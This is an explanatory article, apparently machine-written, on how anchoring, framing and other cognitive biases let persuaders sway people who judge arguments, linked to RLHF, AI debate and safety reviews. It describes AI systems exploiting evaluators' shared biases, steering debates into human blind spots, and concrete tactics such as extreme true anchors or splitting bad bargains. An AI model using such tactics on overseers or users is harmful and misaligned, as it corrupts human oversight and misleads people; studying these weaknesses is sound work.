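# Cognitive biases as attack surfaces: how framing, anchoring and other mental shortcuts can mislead people who evaluate arguments

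## What makes a cognitive bias something a persuader can exploit?

People often have to judge arguments they cannot fully check. A juror cannot rerun the tests behind a forensic report, and anyone who asks an AI system for advice must decide whether to believe the answer. In such cases people rely on mental shortcuts, and psychologists have catalogued the resulting errors since the early 1970s. Many of these errors are predictable in direction, so a speaker who knows the shortcut can sway a judgment without adding any evidence. AI researchers study these errors because developers use human judgments both to train AI systems and to decide whether those systems are safe.

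In an experiment at Brown University, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*) had AI language models argue over short detective stories with known solutions, one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Suppose two participants read the same opening facts and the same case from one side. The other side argues plainly to the first participant, but to the second it makes the same points, from the same evidence, in technical and legalistic language. The second participant has learnt nothing extra about the crime, yet the two may accuse different people. Across 369 participants and four such styles of argument, verdicts moved towards the side using the style by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

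Each participant was an evaluator: a person who must decide whether an answer or argument is right, good or safe.

### Heuristics and the errors they cause

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who built a research programme on this idea, gave an example from eyesight in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks. This rule has some merit because distant objects do look blurrier, but it makes people overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on clear days. A systematic error in judgement like this, whose direction is predictable, is called a cognitive bias.

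"Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" describes three heuristics for uncertain questions. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, estimate numbers by adjusting from a starting value, and categorize things by how closely they resemble a stereotype. In an experiment on resemblance, a description of a person was enough to trigger the shortcut. Participants read descriptions of people drawn from a group of 100 professionals. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. A given description should shift the odds by the same factor in both cases, so the odds that it belonged to an engineer should have been (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times as high in the first case. Both sets of participants gave almost the same probabilities.

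One description was deliberately uninformative. It presented a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and popular with colleagues, details that gave no clue whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. Participants put his chance of being an engineer at 50%, whether they believed engineers made up 70% or 30% of the group. Without any description, they had correctly answered 70% or 30%, so the irrelevant details led them to disregard useful information. The study didn't involve persuasion, but someone trying to win an argument could easily supply a similar description.

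### From bias to attack surface

In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST defines a computer system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the phrase to human thought, citing confidence tricks that exploit people's reliance on authority. An evaluator's attack surface consists of the features of presentation that can change the verdict regardless of the truth. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can often fix a flaw in software without removing anything useful, while an evaluator who gave up a mental shortcut would lose a rule that usually works.

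Plenty of biases never become part of that surface. A bias has to meet three conditions before a persuader can use it.

Its effect needs a predictable direction. If jargon impressed half of all readers and put off the other half just as much, a speaker addressing a crowd would gain nothing from it. (A speaker who knew which reader was which still might.)

The persuader also has to be able to trigger the bias. Tired evaluators may well make worse decisions, but someone writing an argument can't control how tired they are. When Liu and colleagues chose which biases to test, they excluded those that are hard to trigger through text alone, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes.

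A persuader can exploit a bias only if the evaluator also has no easy way to check the claim. Eloquence does little to hide a wrong sum from a reader with a calculator. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, separates crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Fuzziness by itself is harmless, since people can recognise a picture of a bus even though few could specify what makes it one. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and the paper includes among these the task of judging what a set of test results implies about an AI system's behaviour in real use. Sometimes a check exists but takes too much time or effort. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations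 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that an evaluator who has all the information but lacks time, attention or care is in effect seeing only part of it.

### Why a bigger panel does not cure a shared bias

Averaging scores from more evaluators reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Suppose that each evaluator's score for an answer equals its true quality, plus a shared bias *b*, plus a personal error with a standard deviation of *s*. The average of *n* independent scores then differs from the true quality by *b* plus a random error with a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. If *s* is 20 points, 100 evaluators reduce the standard deviation of the random error to 2 points, and 10,000 reduce it to 0.2, but *b* stays the same.

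A bias that evaluators share can lower the accuracy of a majority vote far more than the accuracy of each evaluator. Suppose evaluators each pick the right side of a two-way question 55% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of 1,001 such people is right more than 99.9% of the time. If the false side adopts a style that wins it 8.6 percentage points, the average shift in the detective experiment, each evaluator is right 46.4% of the time, but the majority is right only about 1% of the time. New panels would keep returning the same wrong answer, and an observer could easily mistake that consistency for reliability. Tversky and Kahneman described a similar problem in individuals, who become more confident in a prediction when their pieces of information overlap, even though independent pieces would make the prediction more accurate.

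The same asymmetry arises in AI supervision. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human as a source of answers that a supervision procedure can consult many times. The procedure can correct for random mistakes by sampling enough answers, but to avoid systematic mistakes it has to find different questions that people get right. A low overall error rate is limited reassurance, because the rate depends on which questions come up. People might err on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but two AI systems arguing to win could steer the discussion until most of the questions that reach the human fall within that 1%.

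A system can exploit reviewers' biases without intending to. Bowkis and colleagues note that training a system to earn human approval has an effect similar to deliberate exploitation, because the mistakes left in its work tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misdirecting a person's reasoning. A changed verdict is not a sign of manipulation, because argument is also meant to change minds. It does so by giving evaluators reasons they can examine, such as a proof or a set of measurements.

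Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main proposals. One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the biases in Tversky and Kahneman's catalogue well, but it does not cover nagging and peer pressure, which are hard not to notice. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. Still others emphasize pressure, which matters less when a stranger reads a written argument. The definition above draws on the first two accounts.

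It can be hard to tell whether an influence is manipulative, as a surgeon's choice of words shows. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. Suppose a surgeon who thinks the operation wise says "90% survival" to make the patient more likely to choose it. The statement is true, and the patient could work out the fatality rate from it. Defenders of such nudges add that the surgeon has to use some wording, and even a surgeon who gives both figures must give one first. The encyclopedia replies that passengers in a packed subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Under the hidden-influence account, the surgeon tends to count as a manipulator, however kind the motive.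 Under some versions of the trickery account, the answer depends on whether the surgeon believes the patient will come away with a distorted view of the risk.

Finding out how reliable evaluators are does not require settling that dispute. The wording influences the patient whether or not the surgeon means well, so a useful measurement should not depend on the speaker's intentions.

### The both-sides test

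A longer or better organised argument may win more verdicts because it makes good evidence easier to follow, or only because it looks impressive. To find out which, an experimenter can give the same presentation to the true side for some evaluators and to the false side for others, then check whether evaluators favour whichever side has it.

Let *t* be the share of verdicts that the true side gains when only it uses the style, and *f* the share that the false side gains when only it uses the style. If *t* is large and *f* is close to zero, the style helps people see what the evidence shows. If *f* is as large as *t*, the style is equally persuasive whether or not the claim is true. An experimenter who gave the style only to the true side would see accuracy rise in both cases and could not tell them apart.

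Liu and colleagues used this design. They built 68 debates from four stories. Each story had a plain version and versions in which one side used one of four styles: anchoring (leaning on information that came early), wordiness, logical fallacies or jargon. The opening statements and the text of the side without the style stayed the same. Participants judged one debate each and earned a bonus for accusing the right suspect. The headline figure of 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) is half the difference between the share of participants who chose a side when it had the style and the share who chose it when its opponent had it. This equals the average of *t* and *f*. Moving a style from one side to the other therefore changes a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points.

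The finding is good evidence that presentation changes verdicts, but the 8.6-point average doesn't show how the gain divides between truth and falsehood, which requires knowing *t* and *f* separately. The team had also screened the debates, keeping a styled version only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the styled side and none away from it, so the 8.6 points describe styles already selected for their likely effect. The wordy arguments also contained an additional supporting reason. They had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but some of that may be a legitimate response to the extra reason. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own.

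More generally, the test is limited to questions with known answers, such as puzzles and settled facts. Researchers must then argue that the results carry over to open questions, where evaluators matter most.

### Where AI depends on human verdicts

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, another UK AISI paper, argue that human judgement enters at every stage of getting AI systems to behave as people want, from the choice of training data to the oversight of systems at work. They identify five bottlenecks in human supervision:

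- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and remain in dispute
- too little attention, and too few hours, for the amount of material to be checked
- trouble working out what would have happened otherwise
- checks that reach only as far as the evaluator's own expertise

A persuader can exploit a bias by triggering it, and people who are short of attention or expertise can't easily check the argument. Contested values are a different problem, because two people who want different things may disagree without either making an error of judgement.

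Verdicts have their most direct effect in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue that anchoring and other familiar biases distort this feedback, and that researchers have rarely applied the psychology of bias to judgements of free-form text.

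Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people assess answers that are too hard for them to assess unaided. UK AISI describes the aim as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that each system will expose the other's false claims. In consultancy, the one-sided method used for comparison, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it.

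Safety reviews are harder because reviewers have to combine many partial and overlapping tests into one estimate of the risk a new system poses. Bowkis and colleagues stress that an overly optimistic estimate may be discovered only after the system is in use.

Presentation also affects policy decisions. In a *BMJ* study, Fahey and colleagues showed health authority members trial results for two programmes, one of them breast screening, in several statistical formats. The members were significantly more willing to fund either programme when the benefit was presented as a relative reduction in risk. An official reading an AI-written briefing could be influenced in the same way by the format the AI system chooses.

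Someone who asks a chatbot for everyday advice usually hears no opposing side and has no panel to consult. Liu and colleagues point out that their styles worked without being tailored to the individual reader, and that personalisation would leave more room for manipulation.

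## How does a number seen first pull a later estimate?

An anchor is a number or reference point, seen before a judgement, that pulls the judgement towards itself. In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel gave 10 and 45% when it gave 65. This happened even though participants had watched the number come from a wheel, and paying them for accuracy did not weaken the effect.

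The instructions told participants to reach their estimate by moving up or down from the wheel's number, so this experiment can't show that people do so unprompted. Later studies usually ask only for the comparison and then the estimate, and they still find the effect.

### The anchoring index

*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) defines an anchoring index, which is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. The index is 0 if people ignore the anchors and 1 if the median estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. For the wheel of fortune experiment, it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36.

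Their method also uses a calibration group, whose members estimate the same quantities without seeing an anchor. Researchers use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors. They can then rank each anchored estimate among the unanchored ones, which lets them pool questions about mountains with questions about dates.

Suppose two panels read the same safety argument for a new AI system, except that one copy opens by mentioning a 2% risk of failure and the other a 30% risk. With an index of 0.36, the panels' median estimates of the risk would differ by about 10 percentage points (0.36 × 28). The true gap could easily be smaller or larger, since the index varies between questions and this one comes from a question about the United Nations.

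### Anchors inside a calculation

People can also anchor on a number they have worked out themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Students presumably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

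A number seen first can also mislead people when they combine probabilities. In a study by Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most participants preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the 90% and don't adjust down far enough. The same habit makes people underestimate how often complex systems fail. If a system has 50 essential parts and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. A reader who has just seen "1%" fifty times is likely to guess much lower. An arguer could exploit this using only true numbers, although a reader who knows the formula can quickly calculate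 the right answer.

Even the form of a question can supply an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds were 9 to 1 that the truth lay on a particular side of each value. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds. Their median answer was only 3 to 1, perhaps because they started from even odds. The first group was overconfident and the second somewhat too cautious. So two reviewers with much the same view of a risk may seem to disagree if one is asked for a worst-case figure and the other is asked how likely a given figure is.

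### Three explanations

Psychologists have argued for fifty years about how anchoring works, and each explanation implies different conditions under which a persuader's number would shift an estimate.

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move away from it in steps, and stop at the first value they find plausible. Someone who finds any failure risk between 5% and 20% plausible would stop near 5% if they started at 2% and near 20% if they started at 30%. If this is right, people who have less time to adjust should stay closer to the anchor.

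Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four preregistered studies, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was double or half the true length. A time limit cut the median time on the task from 266 seconds to 124. High hints produced estimates 1,629 km longer than low hints did with the limit and 1,507 km longer without it, and the 122 km gap between these effects was well within chance. Across all four studies, with 898 participants, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). The team concluded that the current version of the model is wrong, but they still regard adjustment as the most promising idea. They suggest that people may move back and forth instead of steadily away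 from the anchor.

In a second account, selective accessibility, the comparison question changes what comes to mind. When people are asked whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres, they consider whether it could be 800 metres tall and think of facts that fit. Those facts are still easy to recall when they make their estimate. This would be the most worrying mechanism for people who judge arguments, because the anchor would bias the evidence they recall as well as the number they write down.

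The evidence for the selective accessibility theory has weakened. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found support for one of its predictions, that an anchor should add little if making the estimate would have brought the same facts to mind anyway. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, found no sign of the proposed mechanism in five experiments, four using a test designed to detect it and one using a different method.

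According to the third account, scale distortion, an anchor changes how people use numbers. After someone has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems short, so they need a bigger number to express the same impression of a tall tower, even though their belief about the tower hasn't changed. On this view, the most recent number on the scale should matter most, and an anchor should lose its effect once other numbers have followed it.

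Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested whether scale distortion could explain anchoring. A device like a slot machine gave 512 participants a random number from 1 to 1,000 for each of 13 objects, and they said whether the object was larger or smaller than that many metres. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, so twelve other questions on the same scale separated each anchor from its estimate. Estimates still rose by about 234 metres as the anchor went from 1 to 1,000. The anchor for the preceding object had no clear effect. Scale distortion can't easily explain the effect of an object's own anchor, though it may still explain some weaker effects, such as one estimate influencing the next.

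Bahník's result, a rise of 234 metres over a range of 999, is a slope of 0.23. With that slope, the invented safety panels would be about 6.5 points apart instead of 10. The result also suggests that a number on the first page of a report could still affect estimates many pages later. Bahník cites earlier experiments in which anchoring lasted a week and, for the prices people would pay, eight weeks.

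A more charitable explanation is that people may treat the anchor as a hint. Experimenters try to rule this out by making the number visibly random, but numbers in real arguments are seldom random. An evaluator who reads "2% risk of failure" in a safety report has some reason to treat the figure as evidence. Doing so becomes a problem when the figure has no basis, or when the evaluator gives it more weight than its source deserves.

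### How large is the effect, and how reliable?

Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 effect sizes from the literature and found an average of g = 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), where g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. If estimates follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means a typical person who saw the high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of those who saw the low one. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, was extensive, but the effect stayed large after corrections for it.

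That average covers very different situations. About 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Effects were weak or absent for incidental numbers, which people happen to see without comparing them with anything. They were also weaker for random numbers, for anchors on a different dimension from the estimate (such as a weight before a height), and when participants had an incentive to be accurate.

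A meta-analysis of this kind compares studies that differ in many ways, so it can't easily isolate what made an effect weaker. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* instead varied the conditions experimentally in one preregistered project with 1,968 participants. More extreme anchors and cognitive load (having something else to keep in mind) strengthened anchoring. Debiasing weakened it, as did less diagnostic anchors, which seemed to reveal less about the answer. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less affected. A page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference.

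*50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version that combined the two projects, notes that they agree on most of this. They disagree about incentives, however. Among the published studies, anchoring was weaker in those that rewarded accuracy, but in the metastudy rewards had little or no effect. The metastudy deserves more weight on this point because it tested the incentive directly, and its result matches what Tversky and Kahneman reported. Paying raters more for correct answers is therefore unlikely to reduce anchoring much.

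The headline number may be too high. Li, Weigel and colleagues (2025), in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects*, estimate that designs in this literature rarely reach 30% statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Low power leads to exaggerated effects as well as missed ones. With 30% power and the usual 5% threshold for significance, an estimate must be at least about 1.4 times the true effect to count as significant. If journals publish mainly significant results, the published effects will be too large.

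The team then repeated a study in which an anchor had raised participants' bids by 31%, increasing the power of the design from 46% to 96%. They found a rise of 3.4%, with a confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%. Other work on prices has also found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, whom Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*, repeated a famous experiment on arbitrary numbers and willingness to pay. They found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reports that early studies on prices found strong effects, while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects.

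These failures don't fully apply to factual estimates. Anchoring was very large in the river study, where participants estimated lengths that few people know. It was also clear when Röseler, Incerti and colleagues used three well-known questions, such as the top speed of a house cat. A panel estimating the failure rate of an unfamiliar system is probably doing something closer to the river task than to bidding in an auction, but this is a guess based on the type of task.

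Anchoring also seems to depend on how people give their answers. Most experiments ask them to type a number, and Röseler and colleagues did not find the usual effect with other formats. In their second study, participants marked the distance between two cities on a line that also showed the anchor. The effect reversed, and raising the anchor by 100 km lowered estimates by about 56 km. In the third, 60 people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and chose between two possible counts of the letter "b". Hints had no reliable effect on their choices, but the sample was smaller than planned, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

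*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) similarly found that irrelevant anchors strongly affected estimates of risk but did not change which treatment people chose. Making the doctors accountable for their judgements did not reduce the bias. An evaluator who only picks the better of two answers may therefore be less vulnerable to anchoring than one who has to estimate a probability. But this protection disappears if a rule turns the estimate into a decision, for example by approving any system whose estimated risk is below 5%.

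Nobody has found a good way to measure who is most easily anchored. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) gathered 41 studies with 9,825 participants. The correlation between a person's susceptibility on one question and on another averaged about 0.13, so how strongly an anchor affected someone once barely predicts how strongly another will affect them.

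Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, designed a study to maximise the reliability of scores for individual susceptibility to anchoring, using varied questions and four scoring methods. Three of the scores had no reliability and the fourth had very little. Yet anchors shifted the estimates on 14 of 17 questions, even though the 78 participants had read an explanation of anchoring and a request to resist it. Existing tests therefore can't help an organisation screen its reviewers for resistance to anchors, or help a persuader pick out the most suggestible reader.

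People do differ consistently in how far they move from their own first estimate towards someone else's advice. This task is related to anchoring, but the person starts with two numbers, their own and the adviser's. It is closer to what happens when a reviewer sees an AI system's answer.

### Which anchors could an arguer use?

An arguer's best anchor is a number that looks relevant to the question. This is the best-supported finding about the choice of anchor, since the metastudy identifies diagnosticity and extremity as the two most important factors, and the meta-analysis also found weaker effects for numbers on other dimensions. Stray numbers make poor anchors, and Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) concluded that their supposed effect does not hold up, as Shanks and colleagues had in 2020. In at least one survey, *Are quality assessments in science affected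 by anchoring effects?*, arbitrary access codes did affect how researchers rated papers they had cited, as did citation counts. Given the larger body of evidence, that result is a reason to keep irrelevant numbers off rating forms, which is easy to do, but not to worry much about them.

More extreme anchors shift estimates further, up to a point. If readers take it seriously, a claim that a system fails once in a billion uses should lead to lower estimates of the failure rate than a claim of once in a thousand. But readers may dismiss a figure that is too extreme as irrelevant, and it may then shift their estimates less than a moderate one would have. An arguer can also introduce an extreme anchor without lying. For example, "Some early critics put the risk at 60%" may be true even if nobody now believes those critics.

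The evidence that mental load strengthens anchoring is weaker. The metastudy found this effect, but an earlier attempt to replicate it had failed. Time pressure had no effect in the four studies by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, but it differs from mental load, so this result and the metastudy's may both be right. If so, a short deadline does less harm than an argument that makes readers hold many things in mind while they estimate. A persuader has some control over that load through the length and complexity of the argument.

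Evaluators can still be anchored when they have the underlying evidence. In *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR-Based Task*, anchoring persisted in virtual reality even though participants had direct access to the information they needed for the estimate. Judging by the metastudy, prior knowledge helps more. Someone who already has a good idea of how often similar systems fail has less need to rely on the figure in the opening paragraph.

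### When the anchor is a claim and not a number

People also use "anchoring" more loosely, for an early claim that shapes how someone reasons about everything after it. A reader who learns first that a suspect was in debt may see a motive in every later detail. The anchoring style in the detective debates by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues was anchoring in this looser sense. Early claims have no scale on which to compute an index, and the mechanism may be quite different, so the large effects for numbers are not evidence that early claims are equally powerful.

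Academic peer review falls somewhere between the two, because reviewers give a numerical score and then read the authors' reply. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers changed their scores in under 10% of reviews after the reply. They may have been too attached to their first verdict, or the replies may have been weak.

*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 108 researchers reviewed a fake paper whose main results appeared in an animated graph. One group saw the graph working. The other saw it frozen on an early frame, where the proposed method scored 2.23 on a five-point scale and the baseline scored 2.21. In the full animation, the method scored 2.63. After the second group had submitted their reviews, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the working graph and let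 them revise their scores.

The frozen graph lowered the first scores for the quality of the paper's evaluation. If reviewers had anchored on those scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the group that saw the working graph from the start, but the two groups' scores were practically indistinguishable. A sample of 108 could miss a small effect, and the correction was unusually easy to accept because it was unambiguous, came with an innocent explanation, and left the reviewers with nothing to defend. Reviewers would have to concede more if a reply said they had misjudged the work, and this trial did not test that.

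## How can wording change a judgement when the facts stay the same?

Unlike an anchor, which gives an evaluator an extra number, wording can shift a judgement without adding any facts. In equivalence framing, a speaker describes the same facts in logically equivalent words that lead to different judgements, as the surgeon did with "90% survival". In emphasis framing, a speaker stresses some true considerations over others so that they weigh more in the judgement. Equivalence framing is easier to study because the facts stay the same, so they can't explain a change in judgement. In emphasis framing, people who hear different considerations may have a good reason to reach different verdicts.

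### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, and that Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A.

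Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Program C has the same outcome as Program A, but only 22% chose it.

The sure programme and the gamble both save 200 people on average, so either choice is defensible. But changing only the wording shifted the share of people who chose the sure programme by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among physicians and university faculty.

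Framing can also lead people to make plainly worse choices. In the same paper, 150 students faced two decisions together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Gambling on the gain and accepting the sure loss would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 other students saw the two packages already added up, all of them chose the better one. Someone who wanted a committee to accept a poor bargain might therefore have more success presenting its halves as separate decisions.

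Describing a risk in stages can make an option look safer than it is. When participants chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 42% chose the $30. Other participants were offered a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with no prize. Players who reached the second stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. The overall chances were the same, yet 74% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman call this the pseudocertainty effect, because the $30 is "sure" only for players who reach the second stage. Similarly, a developer could make a monitor look safer than it is by saying that it stops every attack that arrives by email, if only a quarter of attacks arrive that way.

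### Deriving the reversal from prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky explain this effect with prospect theory, a model of how people choose between risky options. In this model, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final totals. Readers of the "saved" version start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while readers of the "die" version start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

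Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives the usual formula, with typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. A gain of *x* has the value *x*^0.88, and a loss of *x* has the value −2.25 × *x*^0.88. Because the exponent is below 1, each additional life matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. If we leave out the theory's adjustments to probabilities, the score of each programme is its value multiplied by its probability:

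| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | Sure programme |
| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 = −417.7 | Gamble |

The reversal comes entirely from the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the sure programme and the gamble would tie under both wordings. The loss weight multiplies both scores in the bottom row, so the gamble would stay ahead if the weight were any other positive number. The loss weight matters only when people weigh a gain against a loss, as in a coin toss to win or lose $100.

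The calculation predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. The sure programme scores 14% better than the gamble in the "saved" version and 5% worse in the "die" version, but the theory doesn't explain how those margins lead to 72% and 22% of participants choosing it. Kühberger points out that about a quarter of the original participants chose against the theory's prediction, which the theory doesn't explain either. Tversky and Kahneman say that putting the probability adjustments back would widen both margins, because people give moderate and high probabilities less weight than they should.

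### Three ways to reword the same facts

Psychologists usually divide equivalence framing into three types, which differ a good deal in how reliably they work.

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a safer and a riskier option. Suppose a flaw in an AI system exposes 600 companies to data theft. A quick patch would certainly protect 200 of them, while a complete rewrite has a one-third chance of protecting all 600. An official who reads that the patch "protects 200 companies" is more likely to choose it than one who reads that it "leaves 400 companies exposed".

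This effect is robust, though usually smaller than in 1981. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, in which 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap less than half the original one. In a large replication project that included both significant and non-significant results, the effect size was *d* = 0.60, measured on the same scale as the *g* of the anchoring studies. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries produced a similar figure. Another project varied the stakes (human lives, animals, crops or money), the amounts, the probabilities and the layout, and found an average gap of about 26 percentage points. Neither thinking style nor skill with numbers consistently predicts who is susceptible, so choosing numerate reviewers probably wouldn't help much.

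In attribute framing, people rate a single thing after reading a description of either the good or the bad side of one feature. A developer can write that a system passes 97% of its safety tests or that it fails 3%. Piñon and Gambara (2005), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect*, combined 51 papers and found an average effect of *d* = 0.26 for attribute framing, against 0.44 for risky choice. Their estimate for attributes is shaky because economics studies averaged 0.42 while psychology studies averaged −0.25, meaning the bad-sounding description did better. Kühberger considers the evidence for attribute framing positive but thinner than for risky choice. The effect shrinks or disappears when people can try a product, so an evaluator who has spent a day using the system may be less swayed by how the developer words its pass rate.

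Goal framing concerns the reasons for doing something. An auditor could argue that extra tests raise the chance of catching a dangerous flaw, or that skipping them lowers it. Piñon and Gambara report an effect of 0.44 here as well, but they counted any difference between the two wordings as positive, whichever one persuaded more people. Opposite results therefore added up instead of cancelling out. Meta-analyses that keep track of direction find effects of about 0.10 or less, most of them not significant. In one review of messages about sustainable consumption that Kühberger describes, the positive wording worked better in 12 studies and the negative wording in 10. Goal framing is therefore hard to exploit, because a persuader can't easily predict which wording will work better.

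### Half-described options and the order of thoughts

Prospect theory explains the reversal in the disease problem by the way people value numbers. A rival explanation is that the original wording describes Programs A and C incompletely. The description of Program A mentions the 200 survivors but not the 400 deaths, and the description of Program C mentions the deaths but not the survivors. The gamble is always described with both its good and its bad outcome. So readers of the "saved" version compare an option that sounds purely good with a mixed one, and readers of the "die" version compare an option that sounds purely bad with a mixed one. When Kühberger completed the description in a 1995 experiment ("200 people saved and 400 people not saved"), the effect disappeared.

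DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned this idea into a score. A description gets +1 if it mentions only the good outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad one and 0 if it mentions both. The gamble's score minus the sure option's score predicts how attractive the gamble will look. In the original problem, the difference is 0 − 1 = −1 for the "saved" version and 0 − (−1) = +1 for the "die" version, so the gamble should be more popular in the "die" version, and it was. If both options have complete descriptions, the difference is 0 in both versions and the effect should disappear.

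To test this, they wrote nine combinations of descriptions for each version, which allowed 81 comparisons, and gave them to 906 people online and 521 students. The choices concerned a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Depending on the combination, the framing effect grew, vanished or reversed. Prospect theory doesn't predict these differences, because the numbers stayed the same.

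Even when both options had complete descriptions, DeKay and Dou found an effect about half as large as the standard one. Only 97 participants had seen those descriptions, so the result might have been a fluke. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated the experiment with 1,697 people who closely matched US census data, 477 of whom saw complete descriptions, and found the effect again. An evaluator who works out the missing half of every claim should therefore expect to reduce the effect of framing, but not eliminate it.

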